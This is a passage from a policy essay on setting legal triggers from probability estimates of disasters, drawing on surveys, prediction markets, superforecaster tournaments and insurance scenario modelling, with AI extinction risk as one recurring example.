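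The lower figures aren't a correction of the higher ones. If the chance of extinction stayed at 1 in 15 million for every 78 years, humanity would last more than a billion years on average, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that when the institute removed the rarest events from the list of examples, several people chose the lowest number still on it. He said they may have been badly calibrated or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low.

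The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. In the percentage format, the public's median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%, so people could write very small percentages when they wanted to. This suggests that the examples mattered more. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed testing this by giving one group rare examples written as percentages, and another group odds with only common examples, such as a die landing on five.

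### Whether experts would do the same

A commenter on that announcement asked whether the experts' forecasts are just as sensitive to format, and whether the familiar finding that AI experts see a risk of a few percent could as easily have been 1 in 50,000. An institute employee, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The commenter agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. If the odds format lowered the experts' median of 3% by a factor of ten thousand, instead of nearly a million, the median would still fall to about 1 in 330,000.

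The evidence is mixed on whether participants had firm numbers in mind. The tournament's briefing material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of them were 5%, which could have drawn the experts towards that number. But the superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, so they at least were not limited to whole percentages. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants spent four months discussing the risks and barely changed each other's minds. This suggests that their opinions were firm, but someone can be firmly convinced that a risk is serious without having a firm number for it.

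As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. A regulator who convenes a panel could easily do so by randomly assigning half the members to each format.

### Why the numbers move

Some people write "50%" when they mean "I don't know". The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has asked people who gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75 whether they thought the two outcomes were equally likely or were just unsure. Most were just unsure. For a rare event, a few such answers can greatly raise the mean. If everyone who has an opinion puts the risk at 1% and everyone else writes 50%, the mean reaches 5% once about one respondent in twelve has no opinion. The median stays at 1% until half of the respondents have no opinion, but a drafter should still offer "don't know" as an answer and ask anyone who writes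 50% a follow-up question.

People also take hints from the numbers they see. A respondent who has never thought about the probability of extinction needs a starting point, and a list of examples provides one. A percentage scale also provides one, because most percentages people meet in daily life, such as the chance of rain or of a party winning an election, are well above 1%.

Karger thinks that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

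Changing to odds doesn't solve this. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, may work better than percentages for probabilities below 1%. But it warns against comparing figures in the 1-in-X form, because readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. Respondents can also easily make large errors when writing such figures, since one extra zero makes the risk ten times smaller. A fixed denominator ("how many times in a million?") avoids both problems, though it may give respondents another hint about the size of the answer.

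Researchers can test these formats on events with known rates. In 2024 Karger described an experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking about rare events were producing more accurate answers than others. The experiment had only a few hundred participants at that point. Until such work identifies a reliable format, public estimates of very rare events can't be used in a trigger.

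### When the public and researchers agree

Public estimates might be safer to use for events that people don't consider rare. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults the same questions in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as covering both perceptions, such as sights and sounds, and feelings, such as pleasure and pain. The public sample matched the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Of the researchers who received an invitation, 6.2% took part.

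| Probability that an AI system with subjective experience exists | AI researchers: median (mean) | US public: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% (12%) | 5% (16%) |
| By 2034 | 25% (34%) | 30% (36%) |
| By 2100 | 70% (61%) | 60% (58%) |

The two groups' forecasts were very close. A statistical test found no significant difference between the dates by which people in each group thought such a system at least 50% likely. But the public gave a higher chance that no AI system will ever have experiences, with a median of 25% compared with the researchers' 10%.

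The medians don't show how widely the answers varied. If answers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their standard deviation would be about 29 percentage points. For 2100 it was 34 among researchers and 36 among the public, so many people in both groups must have answered near 0% or 100%. The choice of average can also determine whether a law applies. A law that protected AI systems once the chance of experience passed 10% would have applied in 2024 if it used either group's mean, but not if it used either group's median.

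Some respondents had to name years instead of giving probabilities for fixed dates. The public's median year for a 90% chance of AI experience was 2075, although those asked about fixed dates gave only a 60% chance by 2100. The question about years had no "never" option, so respondents who thought AI experience impossible still had to name a year.

Agreement between the groups does not show that either is right. AI researchers know how the systems work, but neither group has a test for experience, and both may have picked up their views from the same public debate. Dreksler and colleagues think the forecasts are probably more useful for understanding current attitudes than for predicting what the technology will do.

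The survey is more useful on attitudes to protection. Respondents said how confident they would need to be that a system has experiences before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median was 67% for the public and 65% for researchers, while Sebo and Long would require only 0.1%. If lawmakers took both the threshold and the probability from this public sample, the law might protect no AI system this century, because the public's median estimate of the chance that an AI system with experiences will exist by 2100 is below 67%.

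Both groups were divided on whether to protect an AI system's welfare for its own sake, even when the question assumed confidence that the system had experiences. They supported protecting animals and the environment far more strongly. They were also more in favor of giving AI systems responsibilities, such as honesty and accountability, than civil or political rights.

The public wanted more caution from developers and governments than the researchers did:

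| Statement about AI systems with subjective experience | Public who agreed | Researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% | 68% |
| Governments should regulate now | 66% | 41% |
| Developers should never choose to build them | 41% | 17% |

The first statement didn't specify whether the safeguards were for people or for the AI systems, and 59% of the public also thought that systems with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without them. A legislature therefore can't count the 85% as support for AI welfare.

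### When the public and insiders disagree

The public expects much slower AI progress than insiders do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while employed adults expected 28%.

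An AI company's staff have seen more of the technology than the public has, but they also have a financial interest in its success. The public has less at stake but may rely on older experience of AI. Surveyed experts have tended to underestimate AI progress, so the more cautious group isn't necessarily the safer source.

The 39% is the share of people who expect the discovery, not the probability that it will happen. It would be the same whether each of them were 51% sure or 99% sure. Using it in a trigger as a 39% chance would repeat the mistake that the blogger titotal found in the Forecasting Research Institute's report on rapid progress.

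In both of the study's groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect jobs. This result is useful for defining events, because a legislature worried about unemployment could ask people who measure AI capabilities what AI will be able to do, without having to settle which group has the better theory of the labour market.

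### What an hour of argument can do

Public estimates can also change quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the talk.

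Participants estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the fifteen who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, which is too few to show a trend. People also became more confident on average, with the largest increase among those who had known little. Most respondents to a survey of the general public would probably be newcomers, so a well-timed campaign could shift the result.

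The study has weaknesses. One of its two authors gave the talk, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard an hour of discussion about the danger. The answer options may also have pushed estimates up. Four of the seven ranges started at 40% or higher, and only one covered everything below 5%, so people who put the risk at 4% would have ticked the same box as people who put it at one in a million.

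The makeup of the audience probably affected its estimates more than the talk did. The audience's median was around 50% before the talk, whereas AI researchers had given a median of 5% to nearly the same question in 2023. The added assumption about companies, the answer ranges and two more years of AI progress could explain some of that gap. But people who choose to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not a random sample of the public. An agency that collects estimates at public hearings would have the same problem.

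### What the public does know

A trigger can still include the public, because people know things about their own lives that forecasters don't. A grid engineer can estimate how long a solar storm would cut the power, but someone who depends on a ventilator at home knows how many hours the battery lasts. If a survey found many such households, the legislature might decide that a blackout becomes a disaster after two days, and change the definition of the event in the solar-storm rule.

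Surveys can also show which events deserve a trigger. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Job loss was the most common fear in every state and was shared by 64% of respondents, while "cognitive dependency" was the second most common overall, at 56%. If a legislature wrote triggers only for extinction, it would leave out what most of these respondents worry about.

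Another reason to ask the public is legitimacy. A trigger burdens people who may never see the disaster it is meant to prevent, and they are more likely to accept the rule if people like them helped to shape it. This applies only to choices, because a vote on a factual question, such as whether an asteroid will hit Earth, would give nobody a reason to accept the answer.

A deliberative poll informs participants in much the same way as a citizens' assembly, but they answer a questionnaire before and after the discussion instead of agreeing on recommendations. Texas electricity companies ran eight such polls in the late 1990s. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable power rose from about half to more than four-fifths. Like the Harvard audience, these customers changed their answers after hearing arguments. But the organisers had chosen them at random and asked them how they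 wanted to spend their own money, which they knew better than anyone else.

### How a survey answer became evidence of damage

Under American law, survey answers can already become an official number. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, makes polluters pay for lost natural resources as well as for the clean-up. Part of that loss has no market price. For example, someone in Ohio who never visits Alaska may still care whether its coast is covered in oil. Economists try to measure such losses by contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay to prevent the damage.

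The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the regulations, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the method was reliable. In their *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), they concluded that such surveys could be "reliable enough to be the starting point" for a court or agency, provided that they closely followed strict guidelines. These included:

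- Interview a random sample, preferably face to face, with at least 1,000 respondents for a single yes-or-no question.
- Describe the damage and the proposed programme accurately, and test beforehand that people understand the description.
- Remind people that they could spend the money on other things.
- Ask how they would vote on a programme that would cost their household a stated amount, instead of asking them to name a figure.
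- Choose the more cautious design when in doubt, so that the survey tends to underestimate the value.
- Show that the answers respond to the size of the damage.

With the voting format, people don't have to invent a number. Interviewers quote each random group a different cost, such as $10, $30, $60 or $120, and analysts work out the cost at which support falls to half. The panel also wanted respondents to be able to decline to vote. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues tested that recommendation in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (1995), with the questionnaire that Alaska had used after the Exxon Valdez spill. They report that the option did not change the split between votes for and against, as long as people who declined to vote were counted as opponents.

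The requirement about the size of the damage addresses a well-known failure. When William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save birds from oil ponds, the average was about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seemed to be expressing concern about birds in general, much as the institute's respondents may have meant only that extinction was unlikely. But *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey, built to test this requirement, in which people would pay more to prevent greater damage.

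NOAA's final regulations, issued in 1996, still allowed contingent valuation. If government trustees follow the regulations when they assess the damage, the Act requires courts to presume that their figure is correct unless the polluter disproves it. Alaska's survey came too early for this presumption, and no judge ruled on its estimate of about $2.8 billion because Exxon settled in 1991.

Scientists supplied the facts, such as how many birds had died and how likely another spill was, and interviewers asked respondents only what preventing the damage was worth to them. A drafter can divide the work in the same way. If a survey found that 100 million households would pay an average of $400 each to avoid a week-long blackout, the loss would be $40 billion, and a $2 billion cost for fully effective transformers would justify a level of 5%. The regulator should also ask a separate random group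 about a two-day blackout. If that group would also pay $400, the survey has failed the panel's test and the legislature shouldn't use it to set the level.

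## Asking markets and skilled forecasters

A regulator can open a forecasting market or hire superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, instead of surveying experts or convening a panel. Both options reward accuracy, because a trader who misjudges the chance of a blackout loses money and a superforecaster who does so damages their record. But the reward only works if someone settles the question soon enough for the forecaster to care.

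### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if a solar storm causes a week-long national blackout within the next year, and nothing otherwise. It trades at 4 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 7% buys 1,000 contracts for $40. By her estimate they are worth $70 on average, so she expects to gain $30, although she will most likely lose the $40. Her order uses up the cheapest offers and raises the price, and she has a reason to keep buying until it reaches 7 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% has the same reason to sell. If the price settles at 6 cents, nobody with money to spare thinks it is worth correcting, and an official can read it as a 6% probability.

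Allensworth (2009), in *Prediction Markets and Law*, gives two reasons to trust a prediction market's price more than one expert's opinion. Traders with money at stake have to set aside their biases, and the price combines what many people know. More confident traders bet more and so move the price more, which makes it more accurate only if they also know more.

### When the price is not the probability

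Fees matter most for rare events. If the exchange charges a cent per contract, the trader in the example stops buying at 6 cents, even though she thinks the event has a 7% chance. A one-cent error hardly matters when the price is 50 cents, but it is a fifth of the price at a 5% trigger level.

Many markets also have few traders. Struct's data page *SCOTUS accepts sports event contract case by December 31, 2026* shows a contract on whether the US Supreme Court would agree to hear such a case. The contract had 173 traders and about $1,700 of liquidity, the money available to trade against. One person with a few thousand dollars could have moved the price a long way, even without knowing anything about the question.

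Prices on long-dated contracts can stay wrong because betting against them ties up money for years. Suppose a ten-year blackout contract that pays $1 trades at 5 cents, and a sceptic thinks the chance of a blackout is 1%. Betting against the blackout costs 95 cents and, by the sceptic's estimate, returns 99 cents on average, a gain of about 0.4% a year. If a savings account pays 4% a year, the sceptic has no financial reason to make the bet that would help correct the price.

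The contract might never trade. The two sides of a new bet put up $1 between them, which would grow to $1.48 in ten years in a savings account at 4%, but the contract pays out only $1. Both sides can expect to beat the savings account only if their probabilities are at least 48 percentage points apart. By 2100 the dollar would have grown to about $18, and no disagreement is large enough for both sides to expect to beat that. An exchange can fix much of this by paying interest on the money it holds, as some do, but traders still have to trust that the exchange will exist in 2100.

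A catastrophe may make the payout worthless. A contract that pays $1 upon human extinction is worth nothing to its buyer, however likely extinction is. For lesser disasters, the market price can overstate or understate the probability. A household that will badly need cash in a blackout might pay 7 cents for a $1 contract on a 5% risk, as a form of insurance, while a trader who expects the exchange to fail along with the grid will pay less than 5 cents.

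People have tried to get around this by paying the worried side first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world still existed at the start of 2030. This was in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year. An ordinary bank loan would also go unpaid after extinction, so the terms reflect the borrower's access to credit as much as the chance of extinction.

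### How accurate markets have been

The best-known results come from elections. *A new approach for regulating information markets* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2006) reports that prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic-run exchange, came closer to the result than polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Allensworth reports that in the last week before presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, the market's average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with more than 1.9 for the polls. These are errors in predicted vote shares, so they don't directly test whether an event priced at 5 cents happens 5% of the time. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien disputed the market's lead in 2008, finding that polls did better after adjusting them for the tendency of early leads to shrink.

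Companies have tested markets against their own experts. Hahn and Tetlock report that Hewlett-Packard's internal markets beat its official sales forecasts 15 times out of 16, while Allensworth says they did so three-quarters of the time.

More recent studies cover much larger markets and report less favorable results. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. Prices predicted the right outcome in 93% of the markets on PredictIt, which capped how much each person could bet, but in only 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, where trading volume was far higher. The exchanges listed different questions, so comparing these percentages isn't a fair way to rank them. But Clinton and Huang also found that identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, so a rule that relies on a price has to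 name the exchange.

Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan (2025) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Prices became more accurate as the closing date approached, but contracts priced below 10 cents were badly overpriced, and their buyers lost over 60% of their money. If that average loss held at 5 cents, the event would happen only about 2% of the time, and a trigger based on the unadjusted price would fire much too easily. Racetrack betting has the same pattern, known as the favourite-longshot bias, perhaps because long shots are more exciting to bet on.

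The bias grows with the time horizon. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found in 2013 that prices were well calibrated shortly before a contract expired but significantly biased for events further away. One would expect this if few people are willing to tie up 95 cents for long to earn 5.

A regulator can also combine many people's forecasts without a market. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) had more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events, some by trading and others by stating probabilities and updating them. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for excessive caution. Their advantage was largest at the start of long questions, which is when a regulator would need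 the forecast for a legal trigger.

### Proposals to regulate by market

Hahn and Tetlock proposed making useful markets legal by moving authority over many of them from the states to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures. The agency would apply an "economic purpose test" and allow only contracts likely to help people hedge a significant financial risk or to provide valuable information for economic decisions. A contract on a week-long blackout should pass on both grounds.

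The economist Robin Hanson would go much further. As Hahn and Tetlock describe his plan, a proposal would become law once an approved market clearly indicated that it would raise national welfare, measured by national income plus things such as lifespan and leisure. A probability trigger is milder because the legislature chooses both the probability level and the response in advance.

Hanson's plan needs a pair of markets that cancel trades if a condition fails. For the transformers, both contracts would pay out on a blackout, but the first would refund everyone if the duty never took effect, and the second would refund everyone if it did. If the first traded at 2 cents and the second at 6 cents, the prices would suggest that the duty removes two-thirds of the risk, a figure the legislature needs when it sets the level. The comparison is misleading if legislators impose the duty only when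 storms look unusually likely, because the first price would then reflect the greater danger as well as the benefit of the transformers.

The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposes having traders predict decisions. In one scheme that Allensworth describes, courts would publish the evidence in many disputes and traders would bet on what a jury would decide. Juries would then hear a small random sample of the cases, and their verdicts would settle the bets on those cases. Market prices would decide the rest. A regulator could adapt this to the solar storm by letting traders bet each year on the probability that a structured panel would give, and convening the panel in one randomly chosen year out of ten. The bets would then settle within months instead of decades. However, the price could be no better than the panel's estimate, because traders would be forecasting that estimate rather than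 the storm.

In a Harvard Law Review note, Allensworth argues that the enthusiasm for forecasting markets is misplaced because they do worst where the law most needs help. Allensworth identifies three such situations.

- Information is scarce or secret. In May 2003 prices implied nearly an 80% chance that the United States would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq by September. Those who know about a terrorist plot have strong reasons not to trade on it.
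- The outcome depends on one person's choice. Hours before President Bush named John Roberts to the Supreme Court, traders gave Edith Clement about an 80% chance and Roberts about 2%.
- The event is catastrophic but unlikely. In one of the note's examples, two experts put the chance of an attack that would cost $500 billion at 1% and 2%, and a precaution costs $7 billion. The precaution is worth buying above 1.4%, so the decision turns on a difference of one percentage point.

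The Roberts case is weak evidence by itself, since 2% events sometimes happen, as the note acknowledges. The third point is the most damaging for triggers, because one percentage point is one cent on the price, and the Kalshi results suggest that errors in low-priced contracts can be larger than that. A panel doesn't have to tie up anyone's money for decades, and its members can forecast extinction without needing to collect a payout, though defenders of markets can reply that panels struggle with the same events.

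Some people also find such markets repugnant. In 2003 the Pentagon sponsored a Policy Analysis Market on political events in the Middle East. Senators had it shut down before it opened because its website had suggested bets on assassination and terrorism.

### The legal position in late 2026

American forecasting markets are now big businesses. Michigan Public's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) reports that sports bets make up 80% or more of typical weekly activity. Kalshi and the CFTC say federal law governs these contracts, but dozens of states say the contracts are gambling and need a state licence.

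Appeals courts disagree about whether states can regulate Kalshi's sports markets. In April a divided Third Circuit found that Kalshi would probably succeed in arguing that federal law bars New Jersey from doing so (Bloomberg Government, *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win*, 2026). In August the Ninth Circuit ruled 3–0 for Nevada, which the journalists Stempel and Raymond reported as the start of a split. In September the Sixth Circuit ruled 3–0 for Ohio and Tennessee, holding that sports contracts are not "swaps", the type of derivative on which the claim to federal control depends (Tupikova, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*, 2026). In November a divided Fourth Circuit panel refused to shield Kalshi from Maryland's gaming law (The Defiant, *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling*, 2026).

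New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to decide, and 38 other states and the District of Columbia have joined Ohio in a supporting brief. Kalshi has until 7 December to respond, according to the docket in *Flaherty v. KalshiEX, LLC* (2026), so the justices have not yet said whether they will take the case.

A blackout contract would have a better claim to federal protection than a bet on a football match, because the federal definition of a swap covers events with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence, and a week without power plainly has one. But if the states win, exchanges could lose most of their income. A contract that a statute relies on could then disappear along with its exchange, so the statute needs a second source for its number.

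The governing statute also lets the CFTC block a contract that it finds contrary to the public interest, if the contract involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or a similar activity that the agency adds by rule. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* describes the rule that the agency approved in early December for applying this power. The agency will weigh a contract's value for hedging and price discovery, much as Hahn and Tetlock proposed, against risks such as manipulation and the misuse of confidential information. If it issues no order within the 90-day review, the contract can stay listed. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

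The agency expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. This is a problem for contracts on harm from AI. A contract on an AI-assisted attack that kills 10,000 people would settle on an unlawful act and probably on terrorism. A contract on an accident with the same death toll might escape review, and one on a solar storm should too. According to LexBlog, the agency's June proposal treated economic indicators and election results, among other subjects, as generally outside the agency's power to block.

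A regulator could avoid some of these problems with a small research market. The Iowa exchange operates under a no-action letter, in which the CFTC's staff say they will not recommend enforcement.

### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters emerged from a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The organisers picked the top 2% of participants each year, and many of them kept forecasting unusually well. Most of the questions were about geopolitics and had answers within about a year. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-led the project, had earlier found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell close to chance about five years ahead.

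The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament tested whether superforecasters agree with experts about much longer horizons. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, first alone and then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, and finally had each team read another team's summary of its arguments. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

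Because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would settle sooner, for persuasive written reasons, and for predicting what other participants would forecast. The last prize rewards people for understanding their opponents, but a whole group can predict one another's forecasts well and still be wrong about what will happen.

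| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2 |

The first row covers all the experts, and each other row covers specialists in that row's risk. The two groups' estimates were closest on nuclear catastrophe, where there is a long record of crises and near misses to draw on, and furthest apart on engineered pathogens, which have no such record.

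Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the superforecasters' and experts' median forecasts on AI. If each side had treated the other's view as good evidence, the medians should have moved closer together. Many superforecasters thought that people who choose to study extinction are likely to overrate it, while many experts thought that the superforecasters hadn't engaged deeply enough with how AI might develop. Both suspicions are plausible, but a regulator couldn't use either to choose between the two medians.

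### What the scores imply for long-run risk

Experts and superforecasters have been about equally accurate overall on the questions settled so far, but experts did better on the four about AI progress. These covered scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI achieved the gold-medal performance in July 2025, while the median expert had expected it in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

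So the experts deserve more trust about the speed of AI progress, but how much more is uncertain because the four results mostly reflect a single surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. Counted as one event, the results favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the four probabilities as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1, which is far too strong.

The experts may still be wrong about extinction. If the superforecasters had been certain of slow progress, became certain of rapid progress, and accepted the experts' view that rapid progress makes an AI catastrophe five times as likely, their estimate would rise from 0.38% to about 1.9%. That is still below the experts' 3%, which should rise too. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what a very capable AI system would do and whether people could stop it, and no forecasting question resolved so far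 tests that.

A regulator therefore has good reason to hire superforecasters for questions that will be answered within a year or two, such as whether an AI system will pass a named hacking test. Their record gives no reason to prefer either their estimate or the experts' for the risk of extinction by 2100. Publishing both groups' medians would at least show whether the choice between them affects whether the legal rule is triggered.

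### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers also put numbers on events without precedent. Some already do so for the US government, whose terrorism insurance programme requires them to estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes one scenario in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters radioactive caesium, which a light wind carries about 10 km to the north-east. Insurers must estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' medical claims.

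In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the political scientist Carpenter (2026) proposes that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The terrorism scenario estimates the losses from an attack, not its likelihood. An AI version would help a legislature estimate the loss when it sets the level, but would not supply the probability to compare with that level.

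The earlier paper adds the missing step, in which one team writes detailed disaster scenarios, underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The process then repeats, so that events nobody had imagined also get estimates. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to be independent of each other. One reason to agree is that each added detail makes a vivid story feel more likely, even though it lowers the story's probability.

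Their simplest model comes from insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The total cost of disasters over a period depends on how many occur and how much each one costs. Suppose underwriters expect a certain kind of AI-assisted cyberattack once in 500 years on average, at a cost of $50 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 2%. A legal trigger would use that 2% probability. Adding up all the scenarios underwriters have listed, without double-counting overlaps, still gives too low a total if they have left out real dangers.

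A premium is harder to interpret than an underwriter's direct estimate. If an insurer charges $3 million a year for a policy that pays $100 million after a disaster, the yearly chance of disaster looks like 3%. But if expenses, profit and the cost of holding reserves take up half the premium, it implies a chance of only 1.5%. Insurers also charge more when they are less sure of their estimate, so the premium can rise even if the estimate stays the same.

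An insurer loses money if it sells a policy that underprices a risk, but it loses nothing if it underestimates that risk on a government questionnaire. Even the prices of real policies give little information about the very worst outcomes, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns. An insurer with $5 billion would lose all of it in either a $50 billion cyberattack or the end of the world, so it would charge no more to cover the end of the world than to cover an equally likely cyberattack of that size.

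## How forecasts change when the law acts on them

A forecaster who knows that an estimate can set off a legal duty has to allow for the duty's effect. If the duty works, it lowers the risk, and the forecast that set it off becomes too high. People who gain or lose from the duty also have a reason to distort the forecast.

### Forecasts that make themselves wrong

Suppose a week-long blackout has an 8% chance of happening within ten years if grid operators keep no spare transformers, and a 1% chance if they keep some. The law requires them to keep spares once the forecast reaches 5%. A forecast of 8% triggers this duty, which cuts the risk to 1%, so the forecast is too high. A forecast of 1% does not trigger it, so the risk stays at 8% and the forecast is too low. No other forecast would be accurate either, because the risk is always either 8% or 1%.

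A market has the same trouble. If traders expect the duty with probability q, a contract that pays $1 after a blackout is worth

price = 8 − 7q cents

The price can therefore settle at 5 cents only if q is 3/7, or about 43%. But the rule always imposes the duty at 5 cents and never at 4.9, so traders who can see the price know whether the duty will apply. For q to be 43%, something else would have to make them unsure. For example, the regulator might draw lots, or the price might hover around 5 cents so that nobody knows where it will be when the regulator reads it.

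The regulator could learn very little from such a price. If the risk were 20% without the transformers and 2% with them, and traders saw a 5/6 chance of the duty, the price would also be 5 cents.

The contradiction arises when the risk is above the trigger level without the duty and below it with the duty, so it affects the precautions that work best. If the transformers only cut the risk from 12% to 6%, a forecast of 6% would set off the duty and remain correct. A response that raises the risk causes a different problem. Suppose an official warning about a weak bank would raise its chance of failing from 3% to 7%, because depositors would rush to withdraw their money. With a 5% trigger, forecasts of 3% and 7% would both be correct, because the first would prevent the warning and the second would cause it.

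The easiest way to avoid this problem is to forecast an event that the duty can't influence. Nothing done to transformers affects solar storms, so the rule could use the probability of a storm above a stated strength. Asteroid warnings also avoid the problem, because telling governments about an asteroid doesn't change its orbit. This is harder for AI accidents, because the law is trying to change most of what leads up to them.

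### What economists have proved

Central banks face the same circularity. In a simple case from Scott Sumner's blog post *Mr. Bernanke*, markets rise because traders expect the Federal Reserve to act, and the Federal Reserve then does nothing because markets have risen.

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, examined a central bank that sets policy to keep private forecasts of inflation on target. Their model assumes that prices adjust slowly and that shocks hit both demand and supply. They show that strict targeting of these forecasts typically leaves no rational expectations equilibrium, meaning no set of forecasts that is right given how the bank will respond to it. If the target were 2% and the bank always succeeded, every forecast would be 2%, and the bank could no longer learn from forecasts what to do. More general rules based on forecasts are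 prone to multiple equilibria. They conclude that private forecasts may be useful, but that the bank also needs an explicit model of the economy.

Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, objects that Bernanke and Woodford assume every forecaster has the same true model. If that were so, the bank could hire one of them. Real forecasters disagree, and Woolsey would combine their forecasts with the bank's own. That is a fair criticism of the model, but the contradiction in the blackout example remains, because even a single forecaster would face it.

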